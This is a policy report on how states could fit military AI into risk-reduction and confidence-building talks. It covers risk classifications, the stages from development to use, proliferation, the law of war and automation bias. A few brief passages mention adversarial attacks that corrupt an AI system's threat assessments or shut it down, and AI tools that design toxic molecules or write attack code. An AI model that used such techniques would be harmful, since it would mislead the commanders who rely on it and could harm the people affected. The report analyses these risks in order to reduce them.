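# Integrating Military AI into Risk-Reduction Talks Between States

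## Risk reduction between states and the military uses of AI

In diplomacy, risk reduction means measures between states that lower the chance of unintended war or escalation without necessarily limiting weapons. Rival powers have used such measures since the Cold War, including hotlines between capitals, advance notice of missile tests, and rules for close encounters between ships and aircraft. Military artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer concern. The term covers a range of software, most of which learns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Armed forces use it to sort intelligence, recognize targets, steer vehicles and advise commanders. The United Nations General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain only in December 2024, and governments are still working out how far the older risk-reduction measures can apply to it.

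Arms control goes further than risk reduction because states agree to limit the number, type, deployment or use of weapons. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict limits on missile defences. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes in *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* that these limits reduced the incentive for a race between offence and defence. Risk reduction can leave every weapon in place, as it did in 1989, when the same two governments signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which set rules for how their forces would behave near each other.

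A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a common form of risk reduction. It is a step, usually voluntary, that makes a state's conduct easier for others to understand, such as a notification or an exchange of information. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other before launching ballistic missiles, so that neither would have to guess whether a test was an attack. In *After the New START treaty*, the Deep Cuts Commission proposes extending that arrangement, and a similar one between Russia and China, to the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States).

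Whether a measure is called arms control or a confidence-building measure (CBM) matters because people expect different things of each. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the plan would not restrain either country's AI development or shift the balance between them, and that it has no means of enforcement or verification. These limits make it a failure as arms control, but Lonergan judges it as a CBM, by whether it makes the two sides a little more transparent to each other.

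### Stability and escalation

Risk reduction between states usually aims at strategic stability. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) defines this as the absence of incentives to launch a nuclear attack (crisis stability) or to build up nuclear forces (arms race stability). Improving one can weaken the other. A state that fears losing its missiles in an attack may build more and feel safer in a crisis, but its neighbour may respond by building more too.

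Governments use the term "strategic stability" more loosely. After a summit in Beijing in 2026, American and Chinese officials both spoke of "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". But the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, took this to include respect for China's "core interests" and for each side's path of development. An American negotiator who proposes an AI measure in the name of strategic stability may therefore find that the Chinese side wants to discuss these broader issues as well as missiles.

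Escalation means the widening or intensifying of a conflict past a threshold that at least one side considers critical. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) follow the common division into three kinds. In deliberate escalation, a state intends to widen or intensify the conflict. India did so in May 2025, when it responded to a terrorist attack in Kashmir with air strikes deep inside Pakistan. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts on purpose but crosses a rival's threshold without realizing it. In autumn 1950, American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border, believing China would stay out. China sent in an army, and the war continued for nearly three more years. Accidental escalation begins with a mistake or an unauthorized act. German bombers hit central London in error in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin the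 next night, and within about two weeks the German air force had begun a sustained bombing campaign against London.

Real events do not always fit one category. In June 2025, in Operation Spider Web, Ukraine attacked airfields across Russia with 117 drones that it had trained with the help of AI. It was apparently targeting the long-range aircraft that had been launching cruise missiles at its cities, but by the estimate Wan cites, 10 to 13 of the disabled bombers could also carry nuclear weapons. The attack was deliberate as a conventional raid, but Moscow had to judge whether it was also an attack on Russia's nuclear deterrent and whether the West had been involved. Its response depended on those judgments. Some Russian military bloggers called for nuclear retaliation, but officials did not take up the call.

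*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, since history has few examples of conflicts that broke out without policymakers' authorization. This is a fair warning against picturing the danger as a malfunction that starts a war by itself. It does less to weaken the case for risk reduction, because leaders can authorize a war on bad information. SIPRI gives the example of a government that comes to see a pre-emptive strike as its best option because its assessments suggest that a nuclear attack is imminent. The decision to strike would be deliberate even if those assessments were wrong, and producing such assessments is now one of the main military uses of AI.

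### What armed forces use AI for

Most military AI is not a weapon. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) inventories military AI for the UN's disarmament research institute. Much of the inventory consists of tools for analysis, planning and supply.

Among military uses of AI, decision-support systems matter most for crises between states. These are programs that help a human decide. A descriptive system organizes data into a picture of the situation, such as a map of where a neighbour's armoured units are. A predictive system estimates what will happen next, such as whether those units will cross the border this week. A prescriptive system recommends a response. One product may do all three. In mission planning, human operators might set limits on area, time and tolerable civilian harm, and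 the software would play through scenarios within those limits and rank the plans. These systems are attractive because they can work through more live data than a human staff could in the same time.

Intelligence and surveillance work supplies much of the information those systems use. Programs search satellite images, sensor readings and intercepted communications for patterns that analysts would miss or find too late. The ability to find a truck on a road can also help to find a mobile missile launcher, so this use of AI has nuclear consequences.

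AI gives vehicles and munitions more autonomy, meaning they can carry out some tasks without a person directing them. A drone with enough autonomy keeps flying and searching after jamming has cut its radio link. Navigation, recognition and coordination with other drones can run without human involvement, though a human may still decide whether to fire. In cyber operations, defenders use AI to monitor networks and recover from intrusions, and attackers use it to improve their own tools. AI is also used for propaganda. During the fighting of May 2025, mainstream broadcasters in both India and Pakistan carried AI-generated stories of captured territory and successful strikes, and Wan records that the Indian armed forces spent substantial resources on countering false reports. Other military uses are more routine, such as predicting engine failures, routing supply convoys and generating realistic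 opponents for training.

AI could also have a role in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their nuclear orders. It could be used in detecting threats, in targeting, or in the decision to use a weapon. Secrecy makes any detailed account partly speculative, as Persi Paoli and colleagues acknowledge. Several nuclear-armed states have declared that they have no plans to bring AI into nuclear decision-making. AI may also be used in the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once in service.

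AI could still affect nuclear crises even if states kept it out of NC3. Nuclear and conventional forces often share satellites, missiles and command links, which specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher fires missiles with either kind of warhead. SIPRI warns that if one state used AI in a cyberattack on a satellite that served both nuclear and conventional forces, the victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were the target.

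### Development, deployment, integration and use

Diplomatic texts often group the "development, deployment and use" of military AI together. It helps to separate these stages and to add integration. For a program that spots missile launchers in satellite images, development means that engineers collect images, train the program and measure its errors. Deployment is when an intelligence unit receives the program and starts to run it. Integration means connecting it to existing forces and command chains, so that a detection goes straight to a targeting cell or a general's screen. Use is when people rely on it in operations, perhaps in a crisis with ten minutes to decide.

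A measure that suits one stage may be useless at another. States could compare testing standards during development without revealing where they had deployed anything, while a hotline call about a strange drone deals almost entirely with use. A fielded system also goes partly back into development when it is updated or moved to another theatre. Persi Paoli and colleagues stress that an AI system's performance can change as it takes in new data, and that a system that passed its tests in a desert may not work in snow.

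### Why counting rules fit AI badly

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, shows what counting weapons requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, and at a missile base the hosts could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them.

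All of this worked because a long-range missile is a large object that comes out of a known factory and stays a missile. Software has none of those properties. Anyone with access to a trained model can copy it in seconds, and inspectors have no factory gate at which to count the copies. A drone's serial number identifies the airframe but not the code inside. One drone may need a pilot while another of the same make finds targets for itself, and a software update could turn either into the other overnight.

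AI is also general-purpose. Military supply software is often civilian software with small changes, so a cap on the underlying technology would also restrict warehouses and hospitals. Companies build most AI, which further complicates a treaty. A government can promise to dismantle its own missiles, but much military AI starts as a commercial product, made by a company that has other customers and is not a party to the treaty. Wan cites SpaceX, which has directly affected military operations in Ukraine, as a reason to include private firms in the discussion.

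A counting rule does not have to be accurate as long as both parties accept it. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20. Neither side normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count, and the negotiators settled on an arbitrary number. States could in principle agree to count something visible in place of AI, such as large uncrewed aircraft or data centres.

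Such a stand-in would track military strength poorly. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that armed forces gain an advantage from technology mainly by working it into training, doctrine and routine. Two armies with equal numbers of drones and chips could therefore differ enormously in what they do with them. Counting a bomber as one warhead is also imprecise, but it at least counts an identifiable weapon.

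Arms control in the broad sense remains possible because states can limit how they use AI without counting it, for example by promising never to let software order a nuclear launch. But most current proposals are for risk reduction, which requires neither an inventory nor a halt to development. Perry World House also thinks that two familiar objections to any agreement on AI are overstated. Armed forces adopt technology slowly, so an agreement could remain useful for years even though the technology moves fast. AI's commercial origins create difficulties but also help negotiators, who can refer to companies' partly public standards and testing practices more easily than to a secret programme. The point about slow adoption holds better for doctrine and command arrangements than for software, which engineers can change in an afternoon.

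### The toolkit in 2026

Any military AI measures would be added to a weakened system of nuclear arms control. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty cap on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972 (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, so verification ended well before the limits did. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep observing the central limits for one more year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally answered. President Trump said that he wanted a new and better treaty, and China refused to join disarmament negotiations "at this stage", arguing that the two larger nuclear powers should cut first. Russia's foreign minister told parliament that his country would stay within the old limits for as long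 as the United States did, but this promise is unilateral and nobody verifies it.

In May the five-yearly review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 member states, ended without an agreed document for the third time running. The treaty's obligations still bind its members, and the next conference is in 2031. Disagreement over Iran blocked the final text. According to the summary in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the fourth and last draft had weaker language on disarmament than the first but fuller language on risk reduction, including confidence-building, crisis communication and contacts between armed forces. It kept a mention of talks on the risks and benefits of emerging technologies, but dropped the parts of risk reduction that bear most directly on AI, which were the references to human control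 over nuclear weapons, entanglement and interference with command systems.

Europe's arrangements for military openness have also decayed. Under the Vienna Document, governments exchange information on their forces and give notice of large exercises. Under the Open Skies Treaty, they allow one another's unarmed aircraft to fly over and photograph their territory. The United States left Open Skies in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021. Neither agreement dealt with AI, but in Wan's view states have lost a standing framework for information exchange and consultation in which they could have raised new capabilities. The United States and China never had a comparable framework. Their senior officials met on nuclear matters in November 2023, but the talks did not continue.

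States are still making some diplomatic efforts to reduce nuclear risks. The State Department said in April 2026 that it had given Russia, China and the P5 detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. On 19 November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, and Putin conceded that the declaration was not ambitious, according to Reuters in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

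The US–China agreement on AI is thin, but according to the American account, it at least set a deadline of November 2026 for the next exchange. Because of contrasts like this one, Perry World House suggests reversing the usual order and using political interest in AI to advance nuclear risk reduction, instead of waiting for the old nuclear talks to recover.

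## Categories of risk from development to use

A government that wants to talk to a rival about military AI first has to say which dangers it means. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a plan for such talks by the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists four functions for the dialogue. The first is setting shared definitions and a shared classification of risks and incidents, and the others are exchanging information, giving notice of incidents and reviewing them afterwards. Researchers have already drawn up several classifications, which overlap a good deal and differ mostly because they were designed for different uses.

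### Existing classifications

In 2023 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published Puscas's *AI and International Security*, which sorts AI risks into two clusters. The first concerns the technology: the built-in limits of AI systems, deliberate attacks on them, and people who trust them too much or too little. The second concerns relations between states: miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. Puscas made the classification to prepare for work on confidence-building measures (CBMs), so it counts as a risk anything that makes armed conflict or tension between states more likely. That definition suits risk reduction well. The classification does not rank the risks or propose measures, and it has no separate category for the law of war.

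A single incident can involve several categories of risk. In one of Puscas's scenarios, an air defence system has eight seconds to respond to a threat. It misidentifies an unusual glare on the horizon as a missile attack and launches interceptors, which another state's early-warning system then classifies as an attack. The scenario combines a technical failure, a miscalculation and an escalation within a minute or so.

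UNIDIR's 2025 grouping is broader. Persi Paoli and colleagues divide the challenges into technological ones, security ones, and legal, policy and ethical ones. They also discuss a possible arms race and cover the law at length. They wanted to give UN members a road map for national, regional and UN action, so they include biased training data and corporate liability alongside nuclear escalation. All of it may deserve attention, but two rivals trying to avoid a war could use only part of it as an agenda.

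An earlier list by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives more weight to the risks of AI that works properly. *AI and International Stability* (2021) separates the ways AI could change war in general from the risks from its technical limits and from its use in particular missions, especially nuclear ones. Reliable systems could speed up combat until commanders lose control of escalation. Leaders might take more risks if fewer of their own soldiers were in danger. They might also misjudge an enemy whose strength lay in software, although CNAS acknowledges that AI-assisted intelligence could instead make military power easier to judge.

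CNAS also pairs the risks it lists with possible CBMs and gives the drawbacks of each. For example, a state that shares its testing methods may make a rival's systems safer but also more effective in war. The list is partly out of date because it describes armed forces that were only beginning to adopt AI. It mostly omits the law of war and names biosecurity and cybersecurity as areas for later study.

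SIPRI sorts risks by where a state uses AI in its armed forces, whether in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), nuclear delivery vehicles, or non-nuclear systems. It designed this scheme only to study nuclear escalation, so the scheme doesn't cover armed groups or harm to civilians. SIPRI adds that the same tool can be more dangerous in one country than in another. Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning, so they have less time to catch an error than China and India, which typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime.

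Small differences between such schemes can matter in a negotiation. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), also published by SIPRI, uses four areas and places early warning with intelligence and surveillance, whereas the three-area scheme counts early threat detection as part of NC3. A promise to keep AI out of NC3 would therefore rule out AI in early warning under the three-area scheme but not under the four-area one.

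Analysts also disagree about how much of the agenda NC3 should take up. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends nuclear arms control as the main reference point because it offers the longest record of hostile powers building agreements they could verify. The Global Challenges Foundation objects that work on emerging technology has focused too narrowly on AI in NC3, and that the growing entanglement of conventional and nuclear missions is arguably more worrying. The objection has merit because a promise about NC3 would not cover an AI-guided conventional attack on a bomber base.

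The European Leadership Network (ELN), a London-based group, wrote its framework for governments to apply to themselves. *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* (Bianco and Paul, 2024) examines how six technologies could together affect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and decisions to use nuclear weapons: AI, autonomous systems and drones, anti-satellite weapons, deepfakes, cyber operations and quantum technologies. It lists fifteen risks at three levels: faults of the technology, problems in operating it, and effects on the strategic balance.

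The ELN framework has two parts. The guardrails are recommendations on assessment, training and good practice, along with public pledges. The self-assessment is a checklist of open questions for governments that are unwilling to adopt the guardrails. A state can start on either immediately without negotiating, which is an advantage when talks have stalled. But an audit that stays inside a defence ministry does not reassure a rival, and only the pledges are public by design. The framework also includes little on conventional crises that don't involve nuclear decisions.

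### The categories at each stage

None of these classifications follows a system from development to use, so the table below does this for seven categories of risk. Each cell lists something a rival could observe, something it might fear and a type of measure that could apply.

| Category | Development | Deployment | Integration | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine error and over-reliance | Visible: published testing policies. Fear: rushed tests. Measure: exchange of testing principles. | Visible: announcements, new equipment. Fear: conditions that the tests never covered. Measure: talks between armed forces on safety practice. | Visible: almost nothing. Fear: a false alarm that reaches commanders unchecked. Measure: pledge to check warnings against a second source. | Visible: a strange or harmful act. Fear: that the act was an order. Measure: incident notification. |
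| Tampering and forgery | Visible: research on attacking AI. Fear: corrupted training data. Measure: joint civilian safety research. | Visible: intrusions that its own defenders detect. Fear: theft of models and data. Measure: agreed definitions of cyber incidents. | Visible: probing of command networks. Fear: false data in warning systems. Measure: pledge not to interfere with NC3. | Visible: a suspicious video or message. Fear: acting on a fake. Measure: verification codes for official channels. |
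| Threats to nuclear retaliation | Visible: budgets, contracts, speeches. Fear: future exposure of hidden forces. Measure: talks on doctrine and purpose. | Visible: new sensors and patrols. Fear: constant tracking. Measure: notice of deployments, off-limits areas. | Visible: exercises that join sensors to strike forces. Fear: preparation for a disarming strike. Measure: notice of exercises. | Visible: pursuit of its forces. Fear: an imminent first strike. Measure: distance rules, crisis calls. |
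| Loss of human control over nuclear weapons | Visible: official statements. Fear: automatic retaliation. Measure: public pledge. | Visible: uncrewed delivery vehicles. Fear: a weapon that nobody can recall. Measure: ban on uncrewed nuclear platforms. | Visible: doctrine, if published. Fear: software that narrows leaders' options. Measure: national safety reviews. | Visible: changes in alert level. Fear: launch on a false warning. Measure: several human approvals, hotlines. |
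| Clashes between autonomous systems | Visible: trials and trade shows. Fear: unknown rules for opening fire. Measure: shared terms for levels of autonomy. | Visible: drones in disputed areas. Fear: an unplanned clash. Measure: markings, off-limits areas. | Visible: swarm exercises. Fear: reactions too fast to stop. Measure: notice of exercises. | Visible: movements and gunfire. Fear: a deliberate attack. Measure: rules of conduct. |
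| Spread to armed groups and weaker states | Visible: open models, commercial drones. Fear: conversion to weapons. Measure: shared tests for dangerous capabilities. | Visible: arms sales. Fear: diversion, untrained users. Measure: conditions on transfers. | Visible: a client's new abilities. Fear: a patron's hidden role. Measure: consultation with suppliers. | Visible: an attack of unclear origin. Fear: a state sponsor. Measure: joint inquiry. |
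| Violations of the law of war | Visible: policy on legal reviews. Fear: weapons that cannot tell civilians from fighters. Measure: exchange of review methods. | Visible: published military manuals. Fear: use outside the reviewed conditions. Measure: repeated reviews. | Visible: very little. Fear: human approval as a formality. Measure: standards for human judgement. | Visible: casualties and wreckage. Fear: deliberate attacks on civilians. Measure: investigation and disclosure. |

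A rival can observe less about integration than about any other category. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, explains why in a reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper from a US-Chinese track-two dialogue, in which experts talk without representing their governments. Outsiders can hardly tell which drones or satellites contain AI, and a state that gave them enough access to find out might expose weaknesses or help foreign spies.

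CNAS points out that other states can see how an autonomous ship or aircraft behaves even though they cannot read its code. Measures for deployment and use can therefore rely partly on what both sides observe, while measures for development and integration depend heavily on what each side says about its own systems. Unfortunately, rivals often start to fear a system during development, when they know least about it.

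### A tool that finds submarines

Suppose a navy builds a program to find submarines in sonar data. Underwater microphones pick up ship engines, whales, rain and cracking ice, and trained operators search this noise for the faint pattern of a submarine. The program would learn that pattern from recordings and flag it sooner than a person could.

A navy developing AI to detect submarines needs recordings of foreign submarines, which are scarce and secret. A rival sees perhaps a budget line, a contract with an acoustics company and a few scientific papers, which may be enough to alarm it. Puscas notes that investment in AI can make an adversary feel vulnerable before any weapon contains the technology, and that the adversary may well overestimate what the technology can do. Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* lists four ways military AI could destabilize deterrence,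 including better intelligence and targeting, which could expose retaliatory forces. The navy cannot offer much reassurance, because publishing the program's error rates would help enemy submarines hide, but it could say what the program is for, such as guarding its own harbours, and describe in general terms how it tests software.

Next the navy installs the program on a dozen frigates without changing how they look from outside. If it also buys uncrewed vessels to tow sonar across the ocean, the rival will notice them but will not know how well the software works. A program trained in cold, deep water may do badly in a warm, shallow strait, but the rival cannot learn this and may plan for the best performance it can imagine. The two governments could agree to keep such vessels out of certain waters, though CNAS warns that this kind of agreement is hardest to reach where states dispute who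 owns the area.

At first the program only marks contacts on an analyst's screen. The navy then connects it to the centre that directs anti-submarine aircraft, so each detection arrives with a suggested flight path. This integration changes the tool's strategic meaning without changing any ship. In Su and colleagues' terms, a surveillance aid has become part of a conventional system with counterforce potential. The rival might guess at the connection if aircraft reached a submarine unusually quickly during an exercise. Advance notice would make the exercise less alarming, but it would not reveal how the navy had linked its systems.

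In a crisis, the program reports a probable submarine and a commander sends a frigate to follow it. The commander may believe it is an attack submarine threatening the fleet, but if it carries nuclear missiles, the rival may conclude that the navy has begun to hunt its deterrent. The rival can now see what the ship and some aircraft are doing, so a rule about keeping a distance, or a call between naval headquarters, could help without either side discussing software.

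The last two rows of the table barely apply to the example. An enemy warship is generally a lawful target in wartime, and few armed groups have any use for a submarine finder, though the navy might sell it to an ally.

### Spread to armed groups and weaker states

AI spreads more easily than most military technology because people can adapt finished software to a new purpose at little cost. Uncrewed vehicles are also fairly cheap, partly because they can do without equipment to defend a crew, and Puscas judges that simple autonomy is not very difficult to add. A research project at the University of Southern Denmark catalogued 24 loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until they find a target) and found that their autonomous functions had grown steadily.

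Armed groups could also use AI to develop other weapons. Puscas cites research from 2022 in which researchers used commercial and open-source software to design new molecules, many of them toxic. Puscas sees few barriers to turning such a design into a physical sample, since many companies sell chemical synthesis. This probably understates the difficulty, because a group would still have to make the substance and deliver it. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that the danger lies in procedural help, which shortens the training a person needs and speeds up trial and error. It notes that a prominent test of AI models mainly measures their hazardous knowledge, which is poor evidence of how much they could help someone carry out the work. The paper also recommends that governments test for high-risk capabilities, including AI agents that search large codebases for flaws and write working attack code.

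The risk from armed groups belongs in talks between states because an attack by such a group can start a crisis between them, as the one in Kashmir did in 2025. AI could make such cases harder to judge. Bianco and Paul expect the combination of cyber tools and deepfakes to obscure whether a threat is real and who is behind it. They also worry that governments are leaving the security of sensitive technology to the private firms that develop it.

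For weaker states, the risk may begin with a legal purchase, because the buyer may have too few people who understand the limits of a system that its maker tested for other conditions. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend strict training requirements in any transfer between governments. They also recommend strict rules for retiring old systems, because the risk of diversion to illegal markets grows as military-grade AI becomes more common.

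Broader controls face political objections. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a reply to Sisson from the Chinese side, Xiao (2025) explains that Beijing regards American export controls as an attempt to contain China and deny it legitimate technological progress. Beijing may see a proposal to stop AI from spreading in the same way. Countries that cannot build their own models similarly complain that limits on open-source models are unfair.

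Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, suggests in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* that states might one day agree on AI non-proliferation, especially to keep AI from states and groups that do not comply with the law of war. Such a restriction would be easier to apply to armed groups than to governments, because weaker states are often allies or customers of a major power. Kahl likewise thinks that Washington and Beijing share an interest in keeping devastating cyber and biological weapons from hostile non-state actors. That shared interest seems the more promising place to begin.

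### Violations of the law of war

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, limits how armed forces may fight. The rule of distinction requires them to tell combatants from civilians, and the rule of proportionality forbids them from causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.

Faulty data in AI systems can lead forces to break both rules. Persi Paoli and colleagues give the example of a region where custom allows civilians to carry arms. A system whose training data left out that custom may report those civilians as threats. If most of the fighters in the data are men, a surveillance drone may also mistake a civilian man for a combatant. AI could also improve compliance. A planning program could use a bomb's blast radius, the population density and the time of day to advise that a strike would be unlawful or that another tactic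 would endanger fewer people.

Assigning responsibility is another problem. If a decision-support system mislabels a building and a crew then destroys it unlawfully, investigators have to divide the blame among the crew, the commander and perhaps the company that wrote the software. International law has no settled way to hold the company liable. Shanahan sees no substantive difference from older weapons, because humans remain accountable whatever means they use. This principle is sound, but it may be hard to apply when nobody can reconstruct why the program labelled the building as it did.

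Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states party to the protocol to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States has not joined the protocol but, as Shanahan describes, conducts its own legal reviews. Reviewers have few precedents for examining algorithms and data, and a system that keeps learning may need repeated checks. Lawyers disagree about how often to conduct these checks and what standard to apply.

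Governments usually negotiate law-of-war questions apart from risk reduction, partly because the law of war limits suffering once fighting has begun, while risk reduction tries to keep fighting from starting or growing. A lawful act can be extremely dangerous, as an attack on an early-warning satellite might be. When a government fighting rebels at home unlawfully bombs a village, there may be no risk of war with another state.

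These risks also call for different kinds of commitment. The law of war already binds states, but they disagree about whether it is sufficient for AI or needs new rules, and about what "meaningful human control" over force would require. Two nuclear powers could wait a long time for a hotline if they made it depend on resolving these disagreements.

Separate talks have reinforced the split. Until late 2024, multilateral talks on military AI dealt almost entirely with lethal autonomous weapons, which states discussed in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Nuclear and cyber questions went to other bodies. Persi Paoli and colleagues want one broad UN process above these specialist talks, partly to keep each on its own subject.

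Systems that are clearly weapons come under Article 36 and into the talks on autonomous weapons, while systems that are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) come into nuclear talks. Many decision-support systems are neither, so they may get too little attention in both settings, even though they can contribute to unlawful strikes and to escalation.

### Which risks to take first

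No pair of governments could negotiate over all 28 cells of the table at once. Sisson describes three ways to choose among the possible causes of a crisis.

The most familiar method of ranking risks multiplies the probability of an event by its seriousness. Suppose that a nuclear crisis would be 10,000 times as serious as a drone collision, and that a collision has a one-in-ten chance of happening this year. The nuclear crisis then ranks higher if its probability is above one in 100,000. Nobody can say whether it is, because armed forces have too few recorded failures to base an estimate on. Sisson acknowledges that no widely accepted method exists for estimating the probability of even a broad category of AI-related crisis.

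Governments could leave out probability and rank risks by severity alone. Shanahan's five tiers, which develop a model by the retired Indian general R. S. Panwar, come close to this. The top tier holds systems that most states would refuse to use or even build, such as AI that replaces human judgement in a nuclear launch. The next two tiers are high-risk and medium-risk weapons, followed by decision-support systems directly linked to combat, and finally office software for tasks such as personnel and finance. Within the weapon tiers, Shanahan also weighs lethality, autonomy, destructive potential and whether the effects are reversible.

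These criteria mostly describe what a system does to its target, and they can miss how a rival would react. The submarine finder would fall in the fourth tier, below every weapon, although it could frighten a nuclear power far more than an armed drone would. Purely defensive autonomous systems would normally count as medium risk, yet the air defence system in Puscas's scenario is purely defensive. Shanahan does say that assessors should also consider context and strategic effects, and talks between rivals would have to rely heavily on those factors.

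Sisson's second method counts the foreseeable scenarios in which each type of system could cause a crisis. It doesn't require estimating probabilities, but nobody can foresee every scenario. The count also depends on how finely analysts divide the scenarios. Ten scenarios of a drone crossing a border would outweigh one of a false nuclear warning, even if the ten differed only in which border was crossed.

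The third method starts with the technologies closest to military use. It is probably the easiest to apply, because officials can check which systems are in trials. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant who replied to Sisson, objects that an immature technology may suddenly come into use. Waiting also lets armed forces grow attached to a system before anyone proposes limits on it. But acting early can also fail. CNAS notes that governments around 1900 correctly foresaw dangers from air-delivered weapons and poison gas but often wrote rules that did not fit the weapons as they later developed.

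Sun proposes a mixed approach in which governments deal first with mature systems and monitor newer ones. This is sensible, though it leaves open how to choose among the mature systems. Sisson claims only that the three methods give the two sides a way to start, and sees no reason to trust one over the others. The question was also open in Europe in 2025, when the European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* urged the European Union to commission research on which AI applications were high-risk.

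Xiao thinks ranking the risks together would be useful even without a firm answer, because it would show each side what the other fears. Kahl would also look for "no-regrets" measures that make sense under any ranking. One candidate is an agreed procedure for reporting that a machine has done something its commanders did not intend. It could help after a drone collision, a false alarm or a frigate's pursuit of the wrong submarine.

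## Machine errors and human reliance on them

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers processing data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile at the country. They soon reported four more launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Relations between the two countries were already very bad, because three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard.

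Petrov reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with five made little sense. He also distrusted the satellite system, which had only recently entered service. Ground radar showed nothing, although any missiles would still have been below its horizon. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as a rocket's flame. Petrov said afterwards that he had been only about half sure the alarm was false.

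Nobody knows what would have followed if he had reported an attack, since his superiors could still have waited for radar confirmation. The warning software of 1983 was far simpler than modern AI. But an error in an AI system would follow much the same path, from a sensor through software and an operator to a leader, and AI affects every step.

### From sensor to decision

The first difficulty is a lack of training data. No armed force has a recording of a real nuclear attack, and even conventional crises between major powers are rare and unlike one another. Developers have to train warning systems on simulations, exercises and missile tests instead, so the systems learn to recognize attacks as their developers imagine them.

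Software trained on examples can fail abruptly when it encounters something unlike them, a weakness engineers call brittleness. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that even changes a person would consider irrelevant can cause such failures. A weapon trained on many landscapes may perform worse in most of them if its developers test and adjust it in only one. The alignment of sun, cloud and satellite in 1983 was an unfamiliar condition of this kind.

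An adversary can also cause errors on purpose. SIPRI describes attacks that make a system produce wrong threat assessments, extract sensitive data from it, or slow it or shut it down when its users need it most. These attacks may also have effects the attacker did not intend. A state that feeds false data into a rival's surveillance software to hide an air raid cannot be sure how else that data will affect the software's output.

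The operator usually sees only the output. In 1983 the output was a simple warning of five missiles, which Petrov could compare with what he knew about nuclear strategy. A recommendation that draws on thousands of images and reports is harder to check, and SIPRI warns that an opaque recommendation can bias a decision maker towards acting. Adding an explanation may not help much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) points out that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

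Operators in a hurry have even less chance to catch a mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the automated systems that tracked aircraft and told friend from foe. The crews' established practice of relying on the automatic settings made matters worse.

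An error may look like a settled assessment by the time it reaches a head of government. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) describe two ways AI could bring a state into a war. Automated defences could start the fighting, for example when uncrewed submarines clash or software responds to a cyberattack. Or a decision-support system could inform leaders who still make the choice themselves. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will mistake fluent text for reasoned judgement and defer to it.

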